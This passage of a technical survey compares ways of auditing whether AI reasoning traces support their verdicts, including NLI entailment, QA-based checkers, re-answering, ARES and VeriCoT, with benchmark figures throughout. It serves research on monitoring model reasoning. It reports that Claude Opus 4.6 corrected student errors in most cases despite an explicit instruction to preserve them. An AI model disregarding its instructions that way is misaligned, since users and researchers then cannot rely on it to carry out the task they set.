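| **Highest in column** | **0.70** | **0.05** |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the checker passes the verdict because the price sentence alone scores high enough, although a strict reader would call that sentence neutral. The contradiction column doesn't show the conflict, because finding it requires combining the first two sentences and converting six weeks into 42 days.

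One problem is that "compliant" means the bid meets every requirement, and a sentence about one requirement can't establish that. The auditor could write a hypothesis for each requirement and keep the lowest score. "The bid meets the delivery deadline" would score low against all three sentences, so the checker would flag the verdict. But it would also flag the verdict if a sentence said the bid promised delivery in three weeks, because that sentence doesn't mention the deadline either.

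Using the whole trace as the premise at least keeps the necessary sentences together. Chen and colleagues found that rewriting the answer sentence to stand alone helped on all five datasets, but using the full passage as the premise worked better still on two. With a long premise, an NLI model also has to combine sentences, which standard training data rarely requires. Demszky and colleagues classified 100 examples from MultiNLI, a widely used training set, and found that 2 required reasoning across sentences and 4 involved quantities. Among 100 examples they had converted from RACE, a collection of English exam questions, 85 required reasoning across sentences.

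Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, trained a model to pick out the sentences that justify an answer. They used an NLI model's judgements of one sentence at a time as training targets, instead of human annotations. The model selected as many sentences as human annotators had when the task was to verify claims against a document, but only 20% as many on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the NLI model labelling most sentences as neutral, since the BoolQ evidence can run to six consecutive sentences, some of which seem irrelevant when read alone.

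Tafjord and colleagues trained a model to judge whether several premises jointly entail a hypothesis, which is the relation an auditor needs. It gives a score of 0.998 to the step from "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal" to "A paperclip is made of metal". The model scores the truth of the premises separately, so it can accept a valid step from a false premise, such as the claim that animals have six legs. However, its premises are short, tidy sentences, which most traces lack.

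### When the trace restates the verdict

The last sentence of the running example, "The bid meets the requirements", is almost identical to the hypothesis. A competent NLI model should score that pair near 1, and if the checker keeps only the highest score, the other sentences have almost no effect on the result. A checker that takes the whole trace at once might still detect the conflict over delivery, but its premise also includes a sentence that states the verdict. Since traces commonly end this way, a high score may show only that the trace's conclusion matches the verdict.

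*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measured how restating the answer in an explanation affects other automatic scores for explanations. *REV* (2022) describes one of these, Rationale Quality, as the gain in a small model's accuracy when it receives the explanation along with the question. Jiang and colleagues appended a sentence such as "The answer is True." to human-written lists of relevant facts for a set of true/false questions, and the average score rose from 0.138 to 0.406. The appended sentence alone also scored 0.406, so the facts added nothing to the score once the text contained the answer.

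The obvious remedy is to delete the restatement before scoring, but this has drawbacks. One is that the checker can no longer detect a failure of conclusion match. In the earlier example, the trace mistakenly ends with "so the bid is compliant" before a verdict of "non-compliant", and deleting that ending hides the mistake.

A reason and a conclusion can also share a sentence. In many traces, the only comparison is in a sentence like "Since six weeks is longer than 30 days, the bid is non-compliant", so deleting the sentence to remove the verdict also removes the comparison. A more careful program can cut just the second half, but it may still miss an earlier paraphrase of the verdict, such as "the bid fails on delivery". Jiang and colleagues describe leaked answers and real reasons as deeply entangled, and warn that simply masking the leaks does not work. Their method trains a small model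 to find the words that reveal the answer, generates versions of the explanation with those words changed, and trains an evaluator to ignore the differences. It scored the facts at 0.115, the facts plus the answer at 0.119, and the answer alone at 0.038. But it needs a labelled dataset and several trained models, and its correlation with human ratings of individual explanations was only 0.36.

Deleting the restated conclusion also makes the checker's task harder. With the conclusion in place, the NLI model only has to recognize a paraphrase, but without it, the model must draw the inference itself, including any arithmetic. It may then flag a good trace because it can't compare weeks with days. Scoring each trace both with and without the restatement is therefore better than relying on either score alone. In the running example, a drop from 0.98 to 0.20 would indicate that the trace reaches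 the verdict but that the checker found little else to support it. A person would still have to decide whether the reasons or the checker were at fault.

### When the model changes its mind

Models trained to reason at length often try out an answer and then reject it. Suppose a trace reads: "The covering letter promises delivery in four weeks, so the bid meets the requirements. However, the signed offer says six weeks, and the signed offer is binding. The bid therefore misses the deadline." The trace doesn't support the verdict "compliant", but a checker that uses only the sentence that best supports the verdict would pass it because of the opening sentence. The same checker would also pass "non-compliant" because of the last sentence.

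Scoring both verdicts exposes the problem, since two high scores mean that the trace supports each verdict at some point, though they don't show whether it is a correction or a muddle. Santano separates "contradictory reasoning", where the trace contains arguments for incompatible conclusions before the answer, from "reasoning reversal", where its final conclusion contradicts the answer. The example is a reversal if the verdict is "compliant", but an ordinary correction that the auditor should pass if the verdict is "non-compliant".

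An auditor can tell a prompted judge how to treat ideas that the reasoning later abandons. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) filters generated reasoning with a judge prompt that allows mistakes the reasoning later corrects, but requires the answer to be "fully justified by the reasoning process as it concludes". A standard NLI model takes only a premise and a hypothesis, so the auditor must handle abandoned ideas by editing the premise. Keeping only the last few sentences would remove the four-week claim, but in a longer trace it might also remove the deadline. Deleting only the sentences that the model later rejected would be safer, but finding them requires much the same understanding as the check itself.

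This also makes it harder to handle restated verdicts by deleting them. In a trace that considers both answers, the final restatement is often the clearest sign of the model's final answer. If the auditor deletes "The bid therefore misses the deadline" from the example, the only conclusion left is the opening one, which the model rejected.

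## Can question answering test the link instead?

An entailment checker gives one score for a whole statement, while checkers based on question answering ask about details of a summary and see whether the source document gives the same answers. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, considered these checkers easier to interpret than entailment checkers but said they need a lot of computation. They are also attractive for checking reasoning traces because a language model that answers a question can combine several sentences and convert weeks into days, which the NLI models had trouble doing.

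### How the original method works

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced a checker called QAGS. It first picks out names and noun phrases in the summary. A second model writes questions that those phrases would answer, and QAGS keeps the 20 most probable ones. A third model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the summary. QAGS then measures the word overlap between the two answers and averages over the K questions:

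score = (1/K) × Σᵢ F1(answer to question i from the source, answer to question i from the summary)

F1 here compares the words in the two answers. In one example, an article names an attacker as Usman Khan and the summary calls him Faisal Khan. The answers share one word out of two, so the wrong name still gets an F1 of 0.5. In another, the question is where some mummified birds were found. The answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" are both right, but they share no words, so their F1 is 0.

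Even with this crude comparison, QAGS correlated at 0.55 with human judgements on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On one-sentence BBC summaries, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.13.

*QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions written from the source, to test whether the summary leaves out anything important. On a set of annotated news summaries, the questions written from the summary gave a correlation of 0.47 with judgements of consistency, and adding the source questions lowered it to 0.42. The source questions are no use for checking verdicts, because a one-word verdict leaves out nearly everything in the trace. *QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarization for languages with fewer resources, still describes both methods as ways to evaluate summaries.

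### Where the errors come in

Wang, Cho and Lewis checked 400 questions and their answers by hand, using the BBC summaries. The answering model got 32.5% of the questions wrong when it read the article, but only 1.75% when it read the summary. Another 8.75% of the questions were nonsense, and 3% had no answer in the summary they came from. In 8% of cases both answers were right but worded too differently for F1 to match them.

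Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, looked for the best version of each component and then swapped out one at a time. These are the balanced accuracies on the validation part of the SummaC benchmark:

| Change to the best version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Ask only about names, instead of all noun phrases | 66.4% |
| Write questions with a smaller T5 model | 67.0% |
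| Answer questions with the weakest model tested | 75.7% |
| Compare answers by word overlap, instead of a trained scorer | 71.7% |
| Compare answers by exact match | 68.4% |
| Drop both rules for unanswerable questions | 67.4% |

Asking only about names worked poorly because summaries contained three names on average, while the other methods of choosing phrases found more than ten. The best question-generation model produced long questions, about 17 tokens each, that mostly copied the summary's wording. The T5 model copied less and sometimes invented details.

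One rule for unanswerable questions discards any that can't be answered from the summary, and the other gives a score of zero to any that can't be answered from the source. Without that penalty, the answering model returns its best guess, which may match the summary only because the same phrase appears in the source in a different context.

The choice of answering model mattered least, which is odd because the one in QAGS was often wrong. QAGS showed the same pattern, since the answering model that did best on a reading benchmark gave the lowest correlation on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Averaging over many questions may hide individual mistakes. When QAGS used 5 questions instead of 20, its correlation on those summaries fell from 0.55 to 0.42.

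On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment checker in the comparison. A combination of QAFactEval and SummaC's learned variant, tuned on labelled examples, reached 79.5%.

*Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (2022) found that these checkers were extremely bad at locating errors in a summary, even though the individual questions should show where it goes wrong. After a study in which people wrote the questions instead, the paper concluded that stronger models alone would not fix the problem.

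### One question is left

A verdict such as "B" contains no names or noun phrases to ask about. Rewriting "compliant" as "The bid meets the tender's requirements" allows only a few questions, such as "What meets the tender's requirements?" The expected answer is "the bid", and the trace in the running example yields the same answer because it ends with "The bid meets the requirements." The verdict passes, even though the question assumes what the auditor wants to test.

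The only useful question is the one the model originally had to answer. An auditor can give an answering model the trace, ask which answer it leads to, and compare the reply with the verdict. No one has to generate questions, and comparing two fixed labels is easy. But the result depends on a single reply from the answering model, so a mistake can't be averaged out across other questions.

If the answering model is given the whole trace from the running example, it may repeat the trace's last sentence, which is the restated-verdict problem. If the auditor deletes that sentence, the model has to compare six weeks with 30 days and should answer "non-compliant". That answer doesn't match the verdict, so the check would catch a case that sentence-by-sentence entailment missed.

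The table below applies the same check to other versions of the example, assuming that the answering model reads carefully and also receives the tender's rules, but not the bid.

| Trace, without its stated conclusion | Verdict | Answer from the trace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks; price under the cap | Compliant | Non-compliant | Flags an unsupported verdict |
| Misreads the bid as four weeks; price under the cap | Compliant | Compliant | Passes a supported but wrong verdict |
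| Six weeks exceeds 30 days (the deleted ending was "so the bid is compliant") | Non-compliant | Non-compliant | Passes, and misses the slip in the ending |
| The bidder's office is abroad, which the tender allows | Non-compliant | Cannot tell | Flags an unsupported verdict |

The last row works only if the model may answer "cannot tell". If it has to choose a label, it might guess "non-compliant", and the verdict would pass the check. The auditor should also let the model give more than one answer, because some traces support several. *Beg to Differ* (2025) has an error category for traces that conclude with several options, such as both A and D, and no clear preference.

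### Asking the same model again

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, have the model that wrote the trace answer the question again. They keep the original problem and the finished reasoning, remove the returned answer, add the words "The final answer is", and let the model write up to 16 more tokens. In their example, the model solves 3(x − 2) = 24. In the trace, it correctly works out that x − 2 = 8 and x = 10, but it then returns 8. When asked again after the same trace, it answers 10, and the mismatch with the returned answer reveals the error.

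The first thing TrAC records is agreement, which is 1 if the new answer is equivalent to the returned one and 0 otherwise. It also records how probable the model found the new answer:

ℓ = (1/L) × Σᵢ log p(vᵢ | problem, trace, cue, earlier answer tokens)

Here v₁ to v_L are the tokens of the new answer and the cue is the added phrase. A logistic regression combines agreement, ℓ, and three confidence measures similar to ℓ. The full version of TrAC adds 27 numbers that describe how uncertain the model was while writing the original response.

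Yu and colleagues tested six models on five sets of mathematics problems. The new answer agreed with the returned one for 87.6% of correct responses but only 24.7% of incorrect ones. Re-answering alone separated correct responses from incorrect ones with an AUC of 83.4, and full TrAC reached 89.4. Generating eight complete responses and counting how many gave the most common answer reached 87.8, at more than twice the running time. These counts cannot separate correct responses from incorrect ones when all eight samples agree. Of the 7,485 responses where that happened, 243 were wrong, and re-answering separated them from the correct ones with an AUC of 83.9.

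Re-answering did less well on a few sets of science and date-reasoning questions, where its average AUC was 68.5, compared with 79.1 for the eight-sample vote.

All of these figures measure how well TrAC detects wrong answers, because the labels came from a program that compared each answer with the known solution. If a trace leads steadily to a wrong answer, TrAC will tend to reproduce that answer and give it a high score. This counts as an error in the study, but an auditor checking for support might want that result. A correct answer that the trace does not justify is still labeled correct. The AUC of 89.4 therefore does not show how many unsupported verdicts TrAC would find.

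### Continuing someone else's mistake

TrAC lets the model answer freely, while forward consistency tells it to follow the reasoning, including any mistakes. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, developed the forward consistency check to help simulate school students for testing AI tutors. They needed traces that lead naturally to a particular wrong answer, and a way to reject traces that don't.

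The procedure removes the last one or two lines of a student's work, where the answer appears. A model then receives the problem and the remaining work, with instructions to continue from that point and preserve all mistakes. The main score is the share of cases in which it arrives at the student's answer:

consistent match = (1/N) × Σᵢ [predicted answer i = student's wrong answer i]

The square brackets equal 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't. The study also measures how often the model gives the correct answer instead, which it treats as repairing the student's mistake. The results below are for 587 test problems from MathDial, a set of tutoring exchanges in which GPT-3.5 played the student. All the models except the fine-tuned Llama had instructions but no worked examples.

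| Model | Student's wrong answer | Correct answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.6% | 70.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.8% | 48.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 49.9% | 17.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.6% | 27.8% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | 70.2% | 4.6% | 25.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 corrected the student in seven cases out of ten, despite an explicit instruction not to. Giving the models five worked examples often helped them match the student, but it raised Opus 4.5's repair rate to 64.7%. These are no longer the strongest models, and the increase from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 suggests that newer ones could be worse at matching the student.

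The repair rates may be somewhat too high. If a student's mistake was in the lines that the researchers removed, the model was finishing correct work and had nothing to repair. The fine-tuned Llama's low rate doesn't rule this out, because that model had trained on 2,220 examples from the same dataset and may have learned which mistakes are likely.

Ikram and colleagues then used the fine-tuned model to filter 26,584 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 had written to fit known wrong answers. The fine-tuned model recovered the intended answer from 42.9% of them. A language model had given 67.3% of the traces the top rating for realism, so many of the traces that looked like believable mistakes didn't lead to the intended answer.

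Even traces that pass may not support their answers. One problem asks how fast a driver must go to finish a 120-mile trip in an hour and a half after driving the first half hour at 60 miles per hour. The correct answer is 90, and the target wrong answer was 60. One trace correctly works out 90, then settles on 60 because the driver had already been going at that speed. It passed both the forward consistency check and the realism check. The consistency check used the student's recorded answer as its reference, so it measures whether a model can recover that answer from the trace, but nobody judged whether the reasons justified it.

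### Scoring confidence instead of an answer

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, proposed a method called RACE that doesn't ask for a new answer. It takes one main response from a model and samples several more, five in the experiments. A smaller model condenses the main trace to its key steps. It then reads the question, those steps and each sampled answer in turn, and RACE records its entropy, which measures how spread out its predictions for the next token are. Low entropy means the model is confident. The alignment score is

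S = (1/N) × Σᵢ H(Aᵢ | Q, C)

where Q is the question, C is the condensed trace, Aᵢ is one of the N sampled answers, and H is the average entropy over the answer's tokens. A high S counts as a sign of a false answer. RACE adds S to three other scores, which cover disagreement among the sampled traces, disagreement among the sampled answers, and the share of names and other entities in the trace that the condensed version leaves out.

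This formula is weak for auditing because entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, not whether the most likely token is the one in the answer. If the condensed trace strongly supports 10 but the sampled answer is 8, the entropy can still be low. The probability of the answer itself, which TrAC uses for its new answers, would show the conflict.

The condensing step could also hide a mismatch, because the smaller model is given the answer before it chooses the steps. Its training examples were summaries that led a larger model to the correct answer, although an NLI filter removed those that differed too much from the trace. Such a model might keep the sentence about the price and drop the one about delivery if the verdict it is given is "compliant".

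Wang, Su and colleagues tested RACE on four sets of factual questions, using a language model to compare its answers with the known ones, so the labels show whether answers were wrong, as with TrAC. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, full RACE had an AUC between 77.6 and 81.0 across five reasoning models. The AUC for the alignment score alone was between 67.3 and 69.4. Removing that score from the full method lowered the AUC by less than one point for every model, so most of RACE's success comes from comparing several responses. An auditor who has only one stored trace and its verdict can't make those comparisons.

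### Is the answering model using the trace?

The main objection to all three methods is that the answering model may not need the trace. It could copy a stated conclusion, solve the problem itself, or repair the reasoning before answering.

Copying is the easiest of these to limit. Forward consistency removes the lines that reveal the answer, and a detector in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) leaves out steps such as "Final Answer:" before it computes its scores. Yu and colleagues deleted nothing, but they reported separate results for the traces that already contained the final answer, about 78% of the total. Re-answering had an AUC of 85.1 on those and 80.4 on the rest, so copying can't explain most of its success. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead builds the control into the score, which measures how well an explanation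 helps an observer predict a model's output while controlling for explanations that give the output away.

Much of what re-answering detects in mathematics is whether the model can get the same answer twice. When Yu and colleagues withheld the trace, so that the model answered from the question alone, their check still had an AUC of 73.4. Guessing gives 50 and the real trace gives 83.4, so about 70% of the improvement over guessing was available without any trace. Shuffling the traces lowered the AUC to 68.1, so the right trace clearly adds something.

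When an answering model repairs errors in a trace, the audit can flag verdicts that follow from the trace and pass verdicts that contradict it. Suppose a trace says, "Six weeks is 28 days, which is within the limit," and the verdict is "compliant". The verdict follows from the trace, but a model that corrects the arithmetic will answer "non-compliant", so the check flags the verdict. If the verdict after the same sentence is "non-compliant", the corrected answer matches it, and the check passes a verdict that contradicts the trace. The more often the model repairs errors, the more the check tests whether the verdict is correct rather than whether the trace supports it.

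TrAC, forward consistency and RACE all give the answering model the question. In a mathematics problem, the question contains every fact needed to solve it, so showing the question also reveals the evidence. Removing the question would be a stricter control, but many traces make little sense without it.

Tender audits are easier in this respect, because the auditor can supply the rules and withhold the bid, as with an entailment checker. If the answering model answers "cannot tell" without the trace and "non-compliant" with it, the trace must have changed its answer. Withholding the bid also prevents the model from correcting a misread delivery time, though it can still correct arithmetic. An auditor can measure that risk by planting errors such as "six weeks is 28 days" in a sample of traces, deleting the traces' conclusions, and counting how often the model gives the correct verdict despite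 the error.

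## Do entailment checkers detect conclusions that do not follow?

A checker that is good at judging whether a passage supports a sentence can still be poor at judging whether a sentence follows from an argument. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) tested a summarization checker, a later version of the T5 model from *TRUE*, on both tasks using the same reasoning traces. The checker beat every language model in the comparison at the first task and came last at the second.

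The REVEAL dataset contains 1,002 answers that three language models wrote to 704 questions, split into 3,360 steps. Annotators first decided whether each step introduces a fact, draws an inference, or does both. They compared the factual steps with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. For the inferences, they judged whether the step follows from the question and the earlier steps, assuming all stated facts are true. For example, one answer lists populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, followed by the inference that Texas has the larger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct. An auditor needs a similar judgement, because whether reasons support a verdict also depends on what they would justify if they were true.

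The table gives macro-F1 scores for both tasks.

| Checker | Does the passage support the step? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on NLI data | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2, prompted | 65.2 | 59.4 |

About 80% of the inferences in the second task are correct, so a checker that accepted all of them would have a macro-F1 of 44. T5 did only slightly better.

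T5 tended to label inferences incorrect, while the prompted models tended to label them correct. T5's F1 was 57.6 on correct inferences and 37.1 on incorrect ones. If 80% of the inferences were correct, T5 passed about 43% of the correct ones and caught about 75% of the incorrect ones. By the same calculation, GPT-3 passed about 91% and caught about 26%. These rates are rough, because the paper also gives figures above 80% for the share of correct inferences. Even so, T5 would send an auditor more than half of the sound inferences for review, and GPT-3 would miss most of the unsound ones.

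Jacovi and colleagues conclude that training on simple factual claims does not carry over to complex logical structures. Two other causes may have contributed. First, people accept looser inferences than NLI models do. In one trace from the pilot phase, the conclusion that more people visit Taco Bell than Roy Rogers rests on Taco Bell having thousands of restaurants and Roy Rogers fewer than 500. The paper lists this inference as correct, although strictly it also depends on how busy the restaurants are. The second possible cause is the conversion problem described earlier. Many traces end with a sentence like "So the answer is no", and the prompt template for this task supplies the earlier steps but not the question. If T5 received the same input, it lacked the information needed to interpret "no".

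### How far the REVEAL result carries

Annotators often disagreed about the labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for inferences. In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five annotators agreed on. Jacovi and colleagues moved those answers to a separate set and tested the checkers only on the rest, so the scores probably overstate how well the checkers would do on a full collection of traces. The difficult set is also relevant to the tender example, because 42% of the 52 inferences that divided the annotators involved a calculation or unit conversion, and 31% had an unclear reference.

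The second task pools inferences from anywhere in a trace, so it gives no separate score for the final step to the verdict. Inferences after an incorrect one have no label. The prompted models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

A third task asked whether the whole trace correctly justifies its answer. The researchers compared a single prompt for the whole trace with a pipeline that judged each step separately and rejected the trace if any step failed. The pipeline raised macro-F1 from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM 2 and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3. This is good evidence for checking traces step by step, but most of the errors the pipeline had to find were factual. In 77.3% of the traces, the retrieved passages did not fully support some factual step, while only 18.5% contained an incorrect inference.

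### Scoring sentences in pairs

Fact-checkers publish explanations with their rulings, so they faced a version of this problem earlier. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, defined three kinds of coherence for such explanations and used NLI models to estimate them. Strong global coherence requires every sentence of the explanation to entail the claim. Weak global coherence requires only that no sentence contradicts the claim. Local coherence requires that no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

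Support depends on the sentences taken together, so it differs from all three kinds of coherence. The running example has weak global coherence and local coherence because none of its sentences contradicts the verdict "compliant" or another sentence. Requiring strong global coherence would rule out the example, but it would also rule out almost any sound argument, since a sentence that only states a rule doesn't entail a verdict by itself.

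Two sets of metrics from 2023 apply NLI to model-written reasoning, and both rely heavily on comparisons between pairs of statements. ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, also scores qualities such as grammar and informativeness. Its self-consistency score depends on the worst contradiction between any two steps:

self-consistency = 1 − max P(step i contradicts step j), over all pairs with j earlier than i

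A companion score instead compares each step with each sentence of the source text. ReCEval, by Prasad and colleagues, tests whether the premises stated in each step entail that step's conclusion. A separate score tests whether the conclusion contradicts anything before it.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue et al., 2025) compares these four scores with other methods, using GPT-4o-mini. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, two sets of traces with labelled errors, the four had macro-F1 values between 41.6 and 57.1. Using all the earlier steps together as the premise gave 59.6 on PRMBench and 69.9 on DeltaBench. According to the paper, pairwise methods cannot detect errors that depend on several claims at once.

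In one of their puzzles, for example, the model receives a list of rules, such as "VD gives H3", and applies them one at a time. One step in its trace uses a rule, "AZ gives SG", that is not on the list. ROSCOE's self-consistency score passes this step because nothing earlier contradicts it. ReCEval's within-step score also passes it because the step states the invented rule as its own premise. The other two scores reject the step, but they also reject a valid step two lines earlier.

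### Do the scores predict wrong answers?

The pairwise approach is still in use. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) include a "local logical coherence" score in a framework for comparing models. They split each response into sentences and run a small NLI model on every consecutive pair. The score is one minus the share of pairs that the NLI model labels as contradictions, averaged over all responses. Neutral pairs don't lower it, and a one-sentence response scores a perfect 1.0.

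Across seven models and four sets of questions, the coherence score had no significant correlation with the share of correct answers (r = −0.083). Phi-2 had the lowest accuracy of the seven models, 42.6%, and the highest coherence score, 0.860.

Şenol and colleagues take the lack of correlation as a sign that the score captures something accuracy does not. But a score that was mostly noise would produce the same result, and some of their figures suggest this explanation. On grade-school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-V3 answered 90.4% correctly but had a coherence score of 0.680, which means that the NLI model saw a contradiction in about a third of consecutive sentence pairs. Solutions with that many real contradictions would be unlikely to reach the right answer so often. The researchers did not compare the score with human judgements of the same traces, but they cite another study in which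 NLI scores correlated with human judgements at 0.453 at most.

A benchmark called R2PE gave a more favourable result, but for a different comparison. Xu, Diao and colleagues, in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, collected five responses to each question from one of six language models, about 38,300 sets in all. They took the most common answer in each set and tried to predict whether it was wrong. The baseline simply counts how many of the five responses give the same answer. Their own method adds a score from SummaC's NLI model, which compares the responses with each other:

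score(R, R′) = minⱼ maxᵢ [P(sentence i of R entails sentence j of R′) − P(sentence i of R contradicts sentence j of R′)]

This score is the simple version of SummaC, except that it subtracts the probability of contradiction and keeps the lowest sentence score instead of the average. The method averages this score over all pairs of responses, then averages the result with the level of agreement among the answers.

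Adding the NLI score raised F1 for detecting wrong answers by 5.1 points on average. Part of the gain comes from flagging more answers, since the baseline had high precision but missed many errors. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, rose by about three points. In one example, four of five responses say that an actor was American, but the correct answer is Canadian. The NLI score detects that the responses disagree about who the actor was, which the answer count misses.

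Xu and colleagues also examined cases in which all five of GPT-4's answers agreed. The added score caught 68 wrong answers that counting matching answers had missed, but it also flagged 53 correct ones. They attributed 18 of these false alarms to mistakes by the NLI model. In another 14, the responses did conflict, although they reached the same correct answer, and in 7 they solved the problem in different ways. Like RACE, this method needs several traces for each question, and five traces can agree on reasons that don't justify the answer.

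### Keeping only the steps that pass

Using the whole trace as the premise avoids the weakness of pairwise scoring, but it lets a bad step count as support for later steps. ARES (You et al.) addresses this by building up the premise one step at a time, usually leaving out steps that failed the entailment check.

ARES starts from a set of base claims that it takes as given, and scores the remaining claims in order:

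1. An entailment model estimates the probability that the claims kept so far entail the next one.
2. ARES keeps the new claim with that probability, so a claim that scores 0.9 stays in the premise nine times out of ten.
3. It moves on to the next claim and continues to the end of the trace.
4. It repeats the whole process N times and averages each claim's entailment probability over the runs.

For claim k, the score is therefore

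τₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ E(claims kept in run i, claim k)

where E is the entailment model's probability. Suppose the base claims are "The tender requires delivery within 30 days" and "The bid promises delivery in six weeks". The trace continues, "Six weeks is 28 days. The bid meets the deadline." Say the entailment model gives the first of these sentences a probability of 0.1. It gives the second 0.9 if the premise includes the bad arithmetic and 0.05 if it doesn't. The second sentence then scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.14. A check that always includes the earlier steps would score it at 0.9.

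The paper proves that, for a trace with m derived claims, N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to keep every score within ε of its true average with probability 1 − δ. For ten claims, with ε and δ both set to 0.1, the bound is 265 runs. ARES reuses repeated queries, and in practice it needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number. The paper's "certified guarantees" cover only this sampling error, so more runs won't correct the entailment model's own mistakes, such as failing to convert weeks into days.

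These are the macro-F1 scores for detecting bad steps with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model:

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | CaptainCookRecipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 64.0 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 63.3 |
| All earlier steps as the premise | 59.6 | 69.9 | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| Only the base claims as the premise | 48.4 | 59.4 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Best of the four ROSCOE and ReCEval scores | 57.0 | 57.1 | 51.3 | 48.3 |
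| One prompt that judges every step | 64.3 | 38.1 | 62.8 | 53.0 |

The large gains are on the last two datasets, which the researchers built so that one error would spread. ClaimTrees contains rule puzzles like the one above, and CaptainCookRecipes is based on the order of steps in recipes. The researchers removed a rule or an ingredient that later steps depend on. On puzzles of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or higher while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On PRMBench and DeltaBench, which contain more natural reasoning, ARES's advantage over using all earlier steps was 4.4 and 0.9 points, respectively. You et al. note that errors spread less in these datasets and that the labels don't always record the spread when it happens. With a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, ARES came first only on ClaimTrees.

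A smaller experiment comes closer to testing verdicts. The researchers took pairs of PRMBench solutions, one original and one with an error added, and tried to identify the original using only the scores of the two final steps. ARES succeeded 66% of the time, a prompted judge 25%, and the check that uses all earlier steps 24%. Guessing would give 50%, so the other two methods probably often gave both final steps the same score. An error in the middle of a solution apparently had little effect on how they scored its final step.

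An auditor has to decide whether this stricter standard is right. Under it, the last sentence in the 28-day example fails because the earlier arithmetic is wrong, even though the sentence follows from the trace. REVEAL would leave such a step unlabelled, and a check that uses all earlier steps would pass it. ARES measures whether a verdict can be derived from the base claims through sound steps, so a low final score doesn't show whether the error is in the last inference or an earlier step, though the earlier steps' scores usually will.

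The choice of base claims matters just as much. If they contain only the tender's rules, nothing entails "The bid promises delivery in six weeks", and ARES will usually drop the sentence and everything that depends on it. The auditor could add the bid itself, but then ARES would also penalize misreadings of the bid, which are failures of correctness. To test support alone, the auditor has to separate the trace's statements about the bid from its inferences and enter those statements as base claims. REVEAL shows that this sorting is hard to automate, since no model had a macro-F1 above 65 when classifying steps as facts, inferences or both.

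### Translating the steps into logic

ARES still relies on a language model to say whether one statement entails another. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give that decision to a logic solver. A language model translates each step into a formula, and the solver, a program called Z3, checks the formula against everything already established. There are three possible results:

- If the established formulas entail the step, VeriCoT accepts it.
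- If they contradict the step, VeriCoT records a contradiction.
- If they do neither, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any that conflict with what is established and asks the solver again. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT records it as ungrounded.

If VeriCoT still cannot translate a step after up to three attempts to extend the vocabulary, it records the step as untranslatable. A trace is valid only if every step passes.

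The search for premises is essential because ordinary reasoning leaves so much unsaid. Without it, 0.6% to 3.3% of traces passed, depending on the dataset, compared with 15.2% to 45.2% with it. The premises can also expose conflicts that no single pair of sentences shows. In one trace about drug delivery, the model wrote that certain channels in cell membranes admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, and later that large therapeutic molecules can pass through them. VeriCoT supplied the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found the contradiction. In the tender example, the equivalent premise would be that six weeks is 42 days.

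Feng and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to write the traces and run the checks. The table's figures for failed traces are calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Traces that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial rule puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
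| SARA (questions on tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 78.8% |

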